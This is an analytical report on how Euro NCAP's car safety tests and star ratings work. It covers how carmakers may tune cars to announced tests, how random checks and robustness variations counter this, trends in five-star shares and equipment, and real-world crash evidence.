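The best evidence on compliance comes from Australia, where Euro NCAP's sister programme ANCAP introduced a similar rule. ANCAP's *Datestamping* (2014) required new advertising for cars rated from July 2014 to show the year of the rating. carsales later found that practice varied. ANCAP's James Goodwin described Mitsubishi as exemplary, and Fiat Chrysler used the stamp on legal advice. Subaru had not been using it but said it would start. These examples cover only a few companies in one country, but they show that publishing the rule did not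 make every advertiser follow it.

Evidence about buyers is weaker. The Punto still sold well in Italy in 2017, and Carscoops quoted Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen as saying that Fiat was selling it at the expense of the "unsuspecting car buyer". But sales figures cannot show whether people misread an old rating, never looked at it or knowingly chose a cheap car. A survey asking recent buyers how many stars their car had and what year it was rated would help distinguish these explanations.

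Under Euro NCAP's rules, age alone is enough to end a rating, even if the car could still earn the same number of stars. The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings* misstates this rule when it says that the Range Rover's five-star rating from 2012 expired in January 2019 because the car no longer met the criteria for five stars.

Euro NCAP's advice also depends on the buyer. It recommends that fleets buy five-star cars with a stamp no more than three years old, but accepts six years for company-car drivers and for people who use their own car for work. It tells private buyers to look for five stars and the most recent test year they can afford. A fleet manager can write the three-year limit into a purchasing policy, while a private buyer has to notice the year in the showroom and know that the tests have changed since then.

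## Finding out whether cars are tuned to the test

A recent year stamp on a Euro NCAP rating shows that a car met demanding requirements, but it may still do much worse if a pedestrian wears a different coat or the driver sits closer to the wheel than the test dummy did. Higher scores after Euro NCAP announces a test can therefore mean that cars have become safer in general, or only under the test's conditions.

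### Three responses to an announced test

A carmaker can raise its score by making the car safer in general. If it fits a better camera and improves the braking software, the car should also stop at speeds and for kinds of pedestrians that no laboratory has tested. It can instead tune the car to the test, as some carmakers did when they removed hazards only from the parts of the dashboard that the dummies' knees would hit. Or it can give the laboratory a car that behaves differently from the ones customers drive, either by specially preparing that car or by writing software that recognises a test and changes the car's behaviour, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests of its diesel cars.

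Two extra tests help to tell these responses apart:

| Response | Same test, car bought from a dealer | Slightly changed test |
|---|---|---|
| General safety gain | Same score | Similar score |
| Gain confined to test conditions | Same score | Much lower score |
| Specially prepared test car | Lower score | Depends on the preparation |
| Software that recognises the test | Same score | Much lower score if the change hides the test |

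Testing a car bought from a dealer can reveal whether the manufacturer specially prepared its test cars, but not whether the software recognises tests, because every car sold would have that software too. To distinguish such software from ordinary tuning, which can look the same, a laboratory would have to change something that identifies the test without making the task harder, for example by dressing the dummy differently or letting a person steer instead of a robot. A bad result would not prove intent, because a system that learned to recognise pedestrians partly from images of the standard dummy might miss a different one without anyone having planned it. Proof of intent would have to come from the software or the company's documents.

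A car may score lower in a changed test because the new conditions are harder, so a lower score alone doesn't prove tuning. It helps to compare several cars that did equally well in the official test. If most of them still brake in the changed test and one does not, the new condition was manageable.

To find out whether an announcement led to tuning, a laboratory also needs to test the previous model. Suppose the old model avoided 40 per cent of collisions in the announced test and the new one avoids 90 per cent. In a similar but unannounced test, the old model avoided 35 per cent. If the new one avoids 80 per cent there, it has gained 45 points, compared with 50 in the announced test, and the car is safer in general. If it avoids only 40 per cent, nearly all the improvement is confined to the announced test.

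### What Euro NCAP found wrong with its own tests

Euro NCAP's 2009 roadmap warned of over-optimization and described two faults in the organization's crash tests. Cars may have earned near-perfect side-impact scores because they were tuned to the test or because the test was too easy. The roadmap cites no results from changed tests that could show which explanation is right.

The extra stiffness that the frontal test had encouraged in large cars was a real gain because it helped keep the cabin intact. But Euro NCAP acknowledged that the test effectively measured only how well a car protected its own occupants in a collision with a vehicle of about the same size. It didn't measure harm to people in a smaller car, so a carmaker could raise its score in ways that made a crash worse for them.

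The same roadmap describes a similar side effect inside the car. Euro NCAP's tests had helped produce cars that slow down more abruptly in a crash, which is harder on children and other people in the back seats. The child protection rating was also valid only with the child seat used in the test. Most parents bought their seats from local shops, so a carmaker could earn a good score with a seat that few of its customers used.

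In 2022 Euro NCAP said that even with more test scenarios, safety technology might not work reliably on real roads, because track tests took place under "very idealised conditions". Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) shows how tightly these conditions are controlled. On a straight approach, the car must stay within 5 cm of its intended path and may exceed the set speed by no more than 1 km/h. The pedestrian dummy's speed may vary by only 0.2 km/h. Laboratories need this precision to compare cars fairly, but few drivers hold their path and speed this steadily as they approach a pedestrian.

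Crash tests have the same weakness. In 2022 Euro NCAP noted that seat belts and airbags optimised for an average-sized driver may not work as well for shorter, taller, older or obese people. Critics had also called some of the head-restraint criteria in its whiplash test counterproductive for women, so the test may have led carmakers to choose worse designs. In its 2023 review, Euro NCAP planned to remove what it called an unintended penalty for people of smaller stature.

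### Trials outside the protocol

While developing the 2026 tests, Euro NCAP tried changing the conditions. Palao and colleagues report trials of four cars in two basic scenarios. In one, an adult pedestrian runs into the road from the far side, and in the other, a stationary car blocks the lane ahead.

The researchers tried 14 variations of the pedestrian test. They placed a speed bump, traffic cones, a parked car or another object near the pedestrian's path. They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, had it jog on the spot and added a second pedestrian. They also made the car weave by about 20 or 40 cm instead of driving straight. In the stationary-car test, they turned the target to different angles and repeated some of the other changes.

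Some cars that scored well in the standard test braked much less effectively after small changes to it. Placing traffic cones beside the road or partly hiding the pedestrian could be enough to cause this, and a slight change in the target's angle sometimes had a disproportionate effect. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position generally impaired braking more than changes to its appearance or surroundings, but some changes of the second kind were critical for particular cars.

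Most systems, however, coped with moderate changes in speed and point of impact, and got worse mainly when they had less time to react. Lane-keeping systems were generally stable too, except when the researchers changed where an oncoming or overtaking vehicle would hit the car. Much of the improvement in automatic braking therefore seems to carry over to conditions similar to those in the test, though the weak spots differ from car to car.

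The trials are good evidence that a car with a high score can still have such weak spots, but four cars are too few to show how common they are. Palao and colleagues call the work exploratory and qualitative. They group the results by the share of runs in which performance got worse, and don't give the speeds at impact. They also did not compare old and new models, so the trials cannot show whether the announcement of a test caused the narrow performance. They conclude that carmakers can optimise systems for a narrow set of tests. It would be harder to establish that a particular company did so deliberately.

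Larger trials are feasible. Anctil reports that the government department Transport Canada and the test company PMG Technologies have carried out more than 11,500 automatic braking tests since 2014. Data on that scale could show how often a car's performance drops sharply between two nearly identical conditions, if the laboratory varied the conditions systematically.

### Getting a car like the ones on sale

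These trials are of little use if the test car differs from the cars on sale. Euro NCAP requires test cars to be type-approved, come from normal production and be chosen at random, ideally from a dealer, a distribution centre or the production line. It also decides at random whether to test a left-hand-drive or right-hand-drive car, which makes it risky for a carmaker to perfect only one version.

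Launch dates make this harder. Carmakers want a rating when a model goes on sale, but dealers may not have any cars before then, and production often changes slightly in the first months. Euro NCAP therefore lets a carmaker have newer parts fitted to a test car if they come from the normal production process, but it doesn't allow prototypes, even of parts that have nothing to do with safety.

If a laboratory finds parts labelled "sample" or "prototype", Euro NCAP repeats the test at the carmaker's expense and holds back the rating until it has the result. For the company's next two models, Euro NCAP also uses stricter selection, such as taking cars from dealer stock, and waits until at least a month after the first deliveries. If the carmaker refuses to pay for a test of the standard car, Euro NCAP may pay for it and publish that it found prototype parts.

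These penalties could deprive a company of launch publicity for three models in a row. But they depend on someone noticing the parts, and an inspector could miss an unlabelled component or a slightly better weld. Buying a few cars anonymously each year and repeating one or two tests would be a stronger check. Euro NCAP's most independent method of choosing cars, which it uses well after launch, is mainly for companies it has already caught.

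Euro NCAP also limits carmakers' influence at the laboratory. A carmaker's staff may ask for changes to the set-up but may not touch anything that affects the result, and the laboratory can send them away for a second offence. No brand may have more than three consecutive assessments at the same laboratory. This limit makes it harder for a carmaker to tune a car to one laboratory's practices or to build too close a relationship with its staff.

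### Checking predicted results at random

Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance scenarios include many more conditions than it can test on a track. Since 2026 it has divided each scenario into a grid, where each cell is a combination of conditions, such as the car's speed and the part of its front that would hit the pedestrian. Before testing begins, the carmaker predicts a result for every cell. Most of the score comes from the standard range, which covers the basic conditions, and a smaller part comes from an extended range with higher speeds or less overlap between the car and the target.

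In many scenarios a prediction can have one of five colours. When the test car approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h, for example, green means the test car avoids the collision, yellow that it hits it at up to 10 km/h, orange at up to 20, brown at up to 30, and red at more than 30. In the standard range these colours are worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The laboratory then checks three to five randomly chosen cells per scenario in the standard range and two in the extended range, leaving out cells the carmaker marked red.

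The grids cover far more than the old tests did. Palao and colleagues give the example of a car in front that suddenly brakes. The old test had four cases, with one combination of speeds and one point of impact. The new scenario has eleven combinations of speeds and seven points of impact, which gives up to 77 cells.

Three random checks are more likely to expose a false prediction when more of the grid is false. Suppose a carmaker predicts green for all 30 cells of an invented scenario, but the car would get red in six of them. The chance that all three checks miss those six is 24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28, or about 50 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one is also about 50 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

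| False cells out of 30 | 1 check | 3 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 28% | 43% | 72% |
| 6 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 15 | 50% | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

A few checks will usually expose a grid that is largely false, but they are likely to miss a small exaggeration. They work better across a whole assessment, which has more than 20 scenarios. If a carmaker made the same six false predictions in each of five scenarios, three checks in each would have about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one.

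Whether a carmaker gains by exaggerating depends on the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught. Euro NCAP lets carmakers state their predictions without evidence. If they do, one failure in three checks cuts the score for that part of the scenario to 67 per cent, and two failures cut it to zero. A carmaker that honestly reported 24 green and six red cells would get 80 per cent of the points. If the penalty applies to the predicted score, claiming that all 30 cells were green would get it 77 per cent on average with three checks and 66 per cent with five. Exaggerating would then lower the score on average, though a company just short of a star threshold might still gamble on the 50 per cent chance of full marks with three checks.

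The penalty is milder if the predictions come from an accepted simulation, where a carmaker that fails two of three checks still keeps 33 per cent. In the example, the exaggerating carmaker would then get about 80 per cent on average, the same as the honest one. The milder rule is reasonable for honest modelling errors, but it makes validation of the simulation the main safeguard against exaggeration.

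Two other rules give carmakers some leeway. The measured speed at impact may differ from the prediction by up to 2 km/h, to allow for differences between laboratories. A carmaker that fails a check can pay for two more runs, and passes if both succeed. If a car brakes as predicted half the time, the extra runs raise its chance of passing from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

Euro NCAP does not routinely test some cells, including those in every head-on scenario, because targets moving at high speed could damage the car or injure people. It selects some of these cells at random and asks the carmaker for evidence from its own simulations or track tests. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test any of them itself, but it normally relies on the carmaker's evidence for some of the most severe crashes in the programme.

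Random checks can show whether the predictions are true, but not whether the car works outside the grid, because a car tuned perfectly to every cell would pass them all. More cells make such tuning harder. If the cells cover most real crash conditions, tuning a car to them is much the same as making it safer.

### Changing the conditions of the test

Euro NCAP uses robustness variations, which it calls layers, to test cars beyond the grid. Some layers change how the target moves or how the person in the test car drives, while others change what the car's sensors detect.

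Euro NCAP randomly picks one movement or driving variation for each scenario and uses it in the checks of the standard range. A pedestrian may start closer to the road, a motorcycle may brake harder, or a crossing car may travel 5 km/h faster or slower than usual. The tested car must do at least as well as predicted, though in some variations it only has to avoid a red result. If it fails, it loses credit for that variation, and the laboratory repeats the check without the variation.

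In another variation, a person takes over from the robots that normally control the steering and accelerator. About four seconds before the expected collision, the test driver starts steering naturally and may look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid reacting to the target. A car may hold back its automatic braking when steering or pedal movements suggest that the driver is in control, so a system that works with a robot at the wheel could fail with an ordinary, distracted driver.

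Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's own data from real roads to assess how a car handles changes in what its sensors see, such as rain, fog, low sun, darkness, roadside clutter and targets of a different type or appearance. Euro NCAP can ask for a track test with clutter, hidden pedestrians, darkness or headlamp glare, but the protocol has no such test for a target with different clothes or a different shape. This is a serious gap, because changing the target's appearance is one of the most direct ways to find out whether a car recognises people in general or mainly the standard dummy. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that Euro NCAP is not fully independent in this part of the assessment and describe the arrangement as transitional.

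Robustness also carries little weight so far. It accounts for about 10 per cent of the points for frontal collisions and lane departures, and none of the points for low-speed collisions until at least 2029. In total, it is worth about eight of the 100 points for crash avoidance, and a car could lose all of them and still meet the five-star minimum.

A single variation is worth even less. All the variations of the test with a pedestrian crossing from the far side, by day and by night, are worth 0.125 points together. Ten variations apply, so each is worth about an eightieth of a point, too little for any carmaker to redesign a sensor. Carmakers have more reason to act if they expect the weight to rise, which Palao and colleagues say is likely in future updates.

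Carmakers could also tune their cars to the variations. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) contains exact drawings of 18 layouts with roadside clutter. One has a street-light pole 23 cm thick, standing 2.5 m from the centre line of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 m from the pedestrian's. Others use a rubbish bin, parked bicycles, four bollards or a dark SUV. The laboratory chooses among the layouts at random, but an engineer can test a car on all 18 beforehand.

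Some carmakers also helped to develop the variations. A project led by the test-track operator AstaZero worked on pedestrian scenarios for the 2026 protocol from May 2024 to August 2025, according to *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, a page by Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, presents work connected with the project, and its co-authors include employees of Toyota and Volvo Cars. Companies that take part may learn the details before their competitors do.

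### Simulations and driving on real roads

Simulation can cover conditions that would take too long or cost too much to test physically. But a carmaker could adjust its simulation until it gives the desired result. Euro NCAP guards against this mainly by comparing some simulated results with physical tests, as it already does for impacts on the far side of the car.

For crash avoidance, Euro NCAP also bars carmakers from using simulation only in the cases that favour them. A carmaker that uses simulation for the standard or extended range must use it for every cell in which it claims a good result, and cannot switch to unsupported predictions where the simulation performs badly. If the simulation does not meet Euro NCAP's acceptance criteria, its results count as unsupported predictions and carry the stricter penalties.

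A few physical tests are still weak evidence that a simulation is accurate in conditions far from those tested. A simulation may match track results at 30 and 40 km/h in daylight and be wrong at 60 km/h in the dark. Physical tests are more informative if they include conditions in which engineers expect the simulation to be inaccurate.

Driving on public roads avoids the standard targets and tidy surroundings of the test track. The on-road checks that Euro NCAP introduced in 2026 cover speed-limit displays and intrusive driver assistance. Checking for intrusive assistance gives some protection against a different kind of tuning, in which a carmaker makes the braking so sensitive that the car does well on the track but brakes for no reason in traffic. If a car brakes especially hard in the tests, the protocol also requires evidence that its false alarms are rare.

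Road tests work well for speed signs, lane markings, warnings and false alarms, but emergency braking still needs a track because nobody can send real pedestrians into a car's path. Road tests are also harder to repeat, because traffic, weather and light change between drives. Several drives per car would help show whether a poor result came from the car or from unusual conditions. According to CarExpert, Euro NCAP plans to extend road tests to more driver-assistance systems in 2029, with long drives in varied conditions.

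### Announcing the area or the exact test points

Carmakers need to know years ahead that Euro NCAP will test how a car reacts when it reverses towards a pedestrian or a motorcyclist crosses its path, so that they can invest in the right sensors and structures. They can do this without knowing the exact speed, angle and clothing that the laboratory will use, and knowing those details would also let them stop improving the car once it performed well under those exact conditions.

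Euro NCAP already separates the two by publishing roadmaps before protocols. The problem starts when the protocol fixes a few test conditions and a carmaker has time to perfect the car for each of them. The engineering software company MathWorks offers the crash-avoidance scenarios for 2026 to 2028 as a simulation package, so the carmaker doesn't have to build the tests itself. Such tools help engineers find real faults early, but they also make it easy to tune a car to the published conditions.

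Euro NCAP can choose how much to reveal:

| What Euro NCAP publishes | What carmakers do not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test points | Nothing important | The four cases of the old test with a braking car |
| A grid with random checks | Which cells the laboratory will check | Crash avoidance since 2026 |
| A range of conditions | Which values within the range it will use | Euro NCAP's aim for future tests |
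| Only the area | How it will run the test | A roadmap before the protocol comes out |

Van Ratingen described the third approach to journalists as "domain definition". Euro NCAP would set limits for the speed and configuration, and could then test anything within them. He wants to use it for crash tests as well as automatic braking because, he acknowledged, carmakers that want five stars will optimise for five stars. He called this "the downside of Euro NCAP".

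A car is harder to tune to a range of test conditions than to a fixed grid. If the grid has tests at 40 and 50 km/h, an engineer can concentrate on those two speeds, but a laboratory that can choose any speed in between could test at 46. A braking system that works at 40 and 50 will usually work at 46 too, so a range is likely to help more with conditions that do not vary smoothly, such as the layout of parked cars or the appearance of a pedestrian.

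Keeping the test points secret also has drawbacks. A carmaker cannot be sure of its car's rating before the launch, and may complain that a rival was given easier test points. The problem is worse in crash tests, because each one destroys a car and Euro NCAP can afford only a few per model. If one car hits a barrier at a slightly harsher angle than another, the difference in their scores may be due more to the angle than to the cars.

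Random selection under fixed rules is therefore safer than letting Euro NCAP test, in van Ratingen's words, "whatever we think is interesting to test". Euro NCAP could publish the range and the selection method in advance, draw the test points after the carmaker has submitted its predictions, and publish the points with the results. Other laboratories could then repeat the tests, and carmakers could check that nobody had singled them out. Euro NCAP could also test every car at some fixed points, so that cars can be compared, and use the random points to check whether each car performs as well elsewhere. If a car did well at the fixed points and badly at the random ones, buyers would need to see both results, because an average could hide the difference.

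## Judging whether the schedule kept the tests ahead of carmakers

If Euro NCAP's revisions kept its tests ahead of carmakers, cars should still have room to score higher, carmakers should have fitted safety equipment sooner than they would have otherwise, and fewer people should have been hurt. Stars are easy to count, but Euro NCAP decides how hard they are to earn. Injuries matter most, but because many other things affect them, it is hard to credit a fall in injuries to the tests, and harder still to credit it to announcing the tests early.

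### Stars among the cars tested

Before Euro NCAP introduced the overall rating in 2009, carsales reported that 97 per cent of the cars tested in one year had earned five stars for adult protection, but none had earned four stars for pedestrian protection.

The new rating was generous at first, and nine in ten cars tested in 2009 got five stars. In Euro NCAP's *2009 Safety Defying Brand Expectation* (2009), van Ratingen predicted more disappointing results for 2010, when the requirements would rise. Euro NCAP (2011) reported that the share of cars with five stars had fallen to 65 per cent.

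The table continues the series with figures from Thatcham Research for 2016 and 2017 and from Euro NCAP for later years.

| Test year | Cars with five stars | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 90% | New overall rating |
| 2010 | 65% of 29 | Raised |
| 2016 | 56% | Raised |
| 2017 | 72% | No major update |
| 2019 | 75% of 55 | Second year of the 2018 update |
| 2022 | 78% of 65 | Third year of the 2020 update |
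| 2023 | 82% of 17 | First year of the 2023 update |
| 2024 | 68% of 41 | Second year |
| 2025 | 70% of 108 | Third year |
| 2026 (July, September and November results) | 88% of 16 | First year of the four-stage scheme |

If the tests stay ahead of carmakers, the share of five-star cars should drop after each update and recover as carmakers catch up. The figures up to 2022 roughly fit this pattern. In 2022, the extra year under the old rules, Euro NCAP gave every car at least four stars.

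The first years of the last two updates do not fit this pattern, with two of the highest five-star shares in the table. The most likely reason is that carmakers rushed to get ratings before the rules tightened. After rating 65 cars in 2022, Euro NCAP issued only 18 ratings in 2023 (Euro NCAP, 2024). Many of the cars that would have struggled under the new rules probably already had a rating. When Euro NCAP rated more cars in 2024, the five-star share fell to 68 per cent, according to its *Year in Numbers 2024*. The 2026 share may fall in the same way, because 2025 was also an unusually busy year for ratings.

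The share of five-star ratings also depends on which ratings are counted. Euro NCAP's *2017 - The Year in Numbers* covers 69 ratings, including second ratings for cars with optional safety packs. New models got five stars in 75 per cent of their ratings, but facelifted and older models did in only 15 per cent. The overall share was 64 per cent, compared with Thatcham's 72 per cent for the same year. The gap between new and old designs is evidence that the 2017 tests measured something carmakers had recently changed. But the older group had only 13 ratings, and its cars were not a random sample.

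Low ratings have become rare. About a quarter of the 2017 ratings were three stars or fewer. Euro NCAP gave three stars to seven of the 166 cars it tested from 2023 to 2025, and no car got fewer. A buyer comparing new cars therefore sees four or five stars on nearly all of them.

### Headroom within the four stages

Stars are a coarse measure of headroom, because Euro NCAP sets the thresholds so that good cars can reach them. The scores for each stage are more informative. The table summarises them for the 16 cars in the 2026 results, with standard equipment. The scores come from Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) for the first two cars, Euro NCAP's September results for four, and Hesse for the other ten.

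| Stage | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 58% | 66.5% | 79% |
| Crash avoidance | 58% | 77.5% | 89% |
| Crash protection | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Post-crash safety | 85% | 92% | 95% |

Most of the points that cars still miss are in the stages that assess electronic systems. The median car missed a third of the points for safe driving but only about a tenth of those for crash protection, which includes the programme's oldest tests. Five-star cars also differed in the new on-road check of how well they recognise speed limits. The AION UT recognised the limit correctly in 68 per cent of cases, the ZEEKR 7GT in 79, the BMW iX3 in 86 and the BMW X5 in 91.

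The higher thresholds already announced will make five stars harder to earn. The X5, the Mercedes-Benz GLE, the iX3 and the 7GT would all keep five stars in 2027 with unchanged scores. The 7GT, which is already on sale, would also keep them in 2028. Its 79 per cent for safe driving would be one point short, but it could make up that point from its 89 per cent for crash avoidance. Most of its rivals would have to improve to keep five stars that year.

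Even a wide spread of scores does not prove that a high-scoring car is safer on the road, because some cars braked much worse in trials outside the protocol.

### Stars among the cars sold

The cars sold in a given year are a different group from the cars tested that year, because a model stays on sale for years after its test. Williams (2017), in *Euro NCAP Roadmap 2025*, put five-star cars at 74 per cent of EU sales in 2016. Thatcham Research put them at 75 per cent for the first three quarters of 2020.

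Many of the stars behind these seemingly steady figures came from easier tests. Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2019* (2020) reports that about half of the 27.2 million cars sold between January 2018 and October 2019 were models rated before 2016. Many of these lacked automatic braking or had an early version with limited functions. In 2019, 71 per cent of cars sold with a valid rating had five stars, according to the same report. Cars with a valid rating made up 92 per cent of sales, so five-star cars made up about 65 per cent of all sales.

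A smaller share of new cars now has a recent rating. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025) reports that 78 per cent of new registrations in the EU and UK in the third quarter of 2025 were of models rated in the previous six years. Another 16 per cent were of models with older ratings, up from 5 per cent in 2019. Tougher tests can't influence the design of a car that the carmaker doesn't submit again.

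Sales figures can also show room for improvement that test results don't show. In 2008, almost every car tested had five stars for adult protection, but the new cars sold in the EU averaged 88 per cent of the points for occupant protection, according to ETSC. Five stars required about 94 per cent. The average also varied by country, and in Norway it was 93 per cent.

The fleet of cars on the road changes even more slowly. SWOV notes that the new five-star cars of 2013 made up only 2.5 per cent of the European fleet. Cars now average 12.5 years old, so a test introduced in 2026 will affect relatively few of the cars involved in crashes before the 2030s.

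### How quickly carmakers fitted the equipment

Autonomous emergency braking (AEB) is the most useful example because Euro NCAP surveyed its availability before giving points for it. In June 2012 Euro NCAP (2012) announced that AEB would count towards its star ratings from 2014. Its survey found that 79 per cent of the models on sale did not offer AEB, and that two-thirds of manufacturers did not offer it on any of their new cars.

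The announcement did not produce quick results. When Euro NCAP repeated the survey in 2013, it found only a modest increase, and most carmakers still had no AEB system, according to Euro NCAP's *On the Road with Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. AEB became much more common once it counted towards a car's score. In 2015, the second year of scoring, it was available on more than 70 per cent of the new cars rated, according to slides on ETSC's website. In 2019 it was standard on 91 per cent of cars tested, three years before EU law required it.

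The announcement may have had an effect despite the delay. A carmaker that reacted in June 2012 would have needed time to choose a supplier, develop the software and put the system into a new model. In the surveys, a company preparing AEB for 2014 would look the same as one doing nothing.

Other systems followed AEB. The table gives the share of tested cars that had each system as standard. The 2017 column covers new models only, while the 2019 column also includes a few related cars that shared a rating.

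| System | First scored | Standard in 2017 | Standard in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | 2009 | 82% | 100% |
| Low-speed AEB | 2014 | 73% | 91% |
| Lane support | 2014 | 55% | 100% |
| AEB for pedestrians | 2016 | 61% | 85% |
| AEB for cyclists | 2018 | Not yet scored | 80% |

AEB for cyclists is the best evidence in the table that carmakers prepare for tests before they start. Four in five cars had it as standard in the second year of scoring, which would have been difficult if carmakers had waited. Similarly, two years after Euro NCAP added a full-width crash test to encourage better protection in the back seats, 94 per cent of new models had rear belts that tighten in a crash and then limit the force on the chest.

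Carmakers do not adopt everything that can raise a car's score. A bonnet that pops up to cushion a pedestrian's head was standard on 27 per cent of new models in 2017 and available on only 18 per cent of cars in 2019. Carmakers could score well without one, because the tests measure how hard the bonnet strikes the head, whatever the design. The average score in the pedestrian impact tests had still nearly doubled in a decade, to 26.8 of 36 points, and counting equipment would have missed most of that improvement.

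It can also exaggerate progress, because two cars with the same equipment may perform very differently. AEB systems tested at higher speeds in 2017 scored between 44 and 94 per cent of the maximum. Tested cars were also better equipped than cars in general. When eight of the ten best-selling cars in Britain had five stars, Thatcham Research found that 52 per cent of the new cars on sale there did not offer AEB at all.

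### What happened to vans

Vans are a rough comparison for cars, because the same companies often make both and sell them in the same countries, but Euro NCAP did not rate commercial vans until 2020. If cheaper sensors alone had spread the new systems, vans should have got them at about the same time as cars. But Euro NCAP found that vans had lagged behind for years, especially in driver assistance. Vans were less likely to have safety systems, and the systems they had worked less well. The 19 vans it tested in 2020 accounted for 98 per cent of European van sales.

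This is good evidence that ratings, or the buyers who read them, made a difference to cars. It isn't conclusive, because van buyers are mostly businesses that look closely at price, and a van's greater weight range may make automatic braking harder to set up.

Euro NCAP's van ratings had less encouraging results. In 2024 most of the vans it tested earned good grades, but mainly with optional equipment that few vans on the market had. Euro NCAP counted these options, which it does not do in a car's basic rating, and so gave van makers less reason to fit the systems to every vehicle. Makers of larger vans upgraded them when the new General Safety Regulation applied, so the law seems to have prompted improvements that four years of ratings had not.

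### Injuries in real crashes

The newest large US study of AEB was published in January 2025 by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government, and covered 98 million vehicles and 21 million crashes. AEB reduced crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead by 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023, so the technology was improving in a country that gave no stars for it. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside the car by only about 9 per cent, so a feature that does well on the test track may do much less on the road.

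The best-known study for Europe and Australia is *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes*, by Fildes and colleagues (2015). They pooled data from several countries and found that cars with low-speed AEB had 38 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars without it. The expected benefit had been smaller. *Implementation of Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* cites analyses that carmakers had submitted to Euro NCAP, which suggested a reduction of more than 25 per cent.

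Fildes and colleagues did not know how far each car had driven, so they used induced exposure, which compares how often a car hits the one ahead with how often it is hit from behind. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) should barely affect how often a car is hit from behind, so that count can stand in for distance driven. Suppose cars without AEB hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 62 times. The estimated reduction is then 38 per cent. If sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, the method exaggerates the benefit. Drivers who chose AEB when it was optional may also have been more careful than others.

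In *Comparison between Euro NCAP test results and real-world crash data* (2010), Kullgren, of the Swedish insurer Folksam, Lie and Tingvall used collisions between two cars in Sweden to study the star ratings themselves. They found that the risk of death was 68 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points. The risk of death or serious injury was 23 per cent lower, plus or minus 8 points. The estimate for deaths alone is less certain because few crashes are fatal.

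In an earlier Swedish study, *How do Euro NCAP results correlate with real-life injury risks?* (2002), Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This was an average, and models with the same rating varied widely.

Both studies compare the two drivers in each collision, which removes many differences between crashes. The relative risk is:

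(crashes that injure both drivers + crashes that injure only the driver of the rated car) ÷ (crashes that injure both drivers + crashes that injure only the other driver)

Suppose both drivers suffer serious injuries in 20 crashes, only the driver of the five-star car in 50, and only the other driver in 80. The five-star car's driver is then seriously injured in 70 crashes and the other driver in 100. The relative risk is 70 ÷ 100, so the five-star car's driver has a 30 per cent lower risk.

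But that number can improve without the five-star car protecting its driver any better. If the car is stiff and injures only the other driver in 120 crashes instead of 80, the relative risk falls to 70 ÷ 140, or half. Euro NCAP's old frontal test did encourage carmakers to make large cars stiffer. Weight has a similar effect because the heavier of two cars slows less abruptly, and researchers adjust for it. Cars with more stars were also usually newer designs, and some had been developed after the EU introduced its front and side impact rules in 1998.

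SWOV reports a similar link for pedestrians, who had a lower risk of injury when the car that hit them had a better pedestrian rating. These studies give good reason to think the tests measured something relevant to real crashes. They can't show whether cars would have improved as much under a fixed test, or under new tests that Euro NCAP had not announced in advance. They also mostly concern the old adult rating, so they are weak evidence about the current scheme, in which a car can lose stars over driver monitoring or rescue sheets.

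### Where the lives-saved figures come from

Euro NCAP's supporters often cite much larger effects. The AA, a British motoring organisation, says the programme had saved more than 78,000 lives across Europe by its twentieth anniversary in February 2017. Van Ratingen's 2025 slides say Euro NCAP had "helped save" an estimated 135,000 lives, but give no method for the estimate.

A British press release from the anniversary, *15,000 Killed and Seriously Injured Saved Annually in the UK*, says that deaths and serious injuries among car occupants fell by 63 per cent over 20 years, and equates this with 15,000 fewer a year and 182,000 fewer in total. If 15,000 is 63 per cent of the starting number, the annual total fell from about 23,800 to 8,800. The "saved" figure therefore appears to be the whole fall since 1997, including any part due to better roads, drink-driving enforcement or medical care.

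The result depends heavily on how these casualties would have changed without Euro NCAP. If we assume they would have fallen by 3 per cent a year, there would have been about 12,900 a year after 20 years, and the programme's share of the annual saving would be about 4,100 instead of 15,000.

The European totals raise the same problem. The number of lives saved rose from 78,000 in February 2017 to 135,000 in November 2025, which implies about 6,500 a year, compared with 3,900 a year in the first two decades. That could reflect safer cars spreading through the fleet, but a running total of how far each year's deaths were below the 1997 level would also grow faster as deaths fell. According to the same slides, EU road deaths have fallen by about 45 per cent since 2008, but the decline has slowed. SWOV considers the net effect of Euro NCAP hard to quantify, partly because hardly any data exist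 on how many cars on the road have each rating.

### The United States and China

The US programme shows what can happen without regular revisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided on a major overhaul in 2008, when nearly all the vehicles it rated had four or five stars, and applied it from model year 2011. Ratings then clustered near the top again. In December 2015 NHTSA proposed another overhaul for model year 2019 but never adopted it. Euro NCAP made main updates in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2026.

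Publishing a plan does not guarantee regular updates. After Congress ordered it to plan further ahead, NHTSA adopted a ten-year roadmap in November 2024, running to 2033. It also decided that from model year 2026 it would tell buyers whether a car has four more technologies: pedestrian AEB, lane keeping assistance, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. These do not affect the car's star rating. In September 2025, NHTSA postponed the additions to model year 2027.

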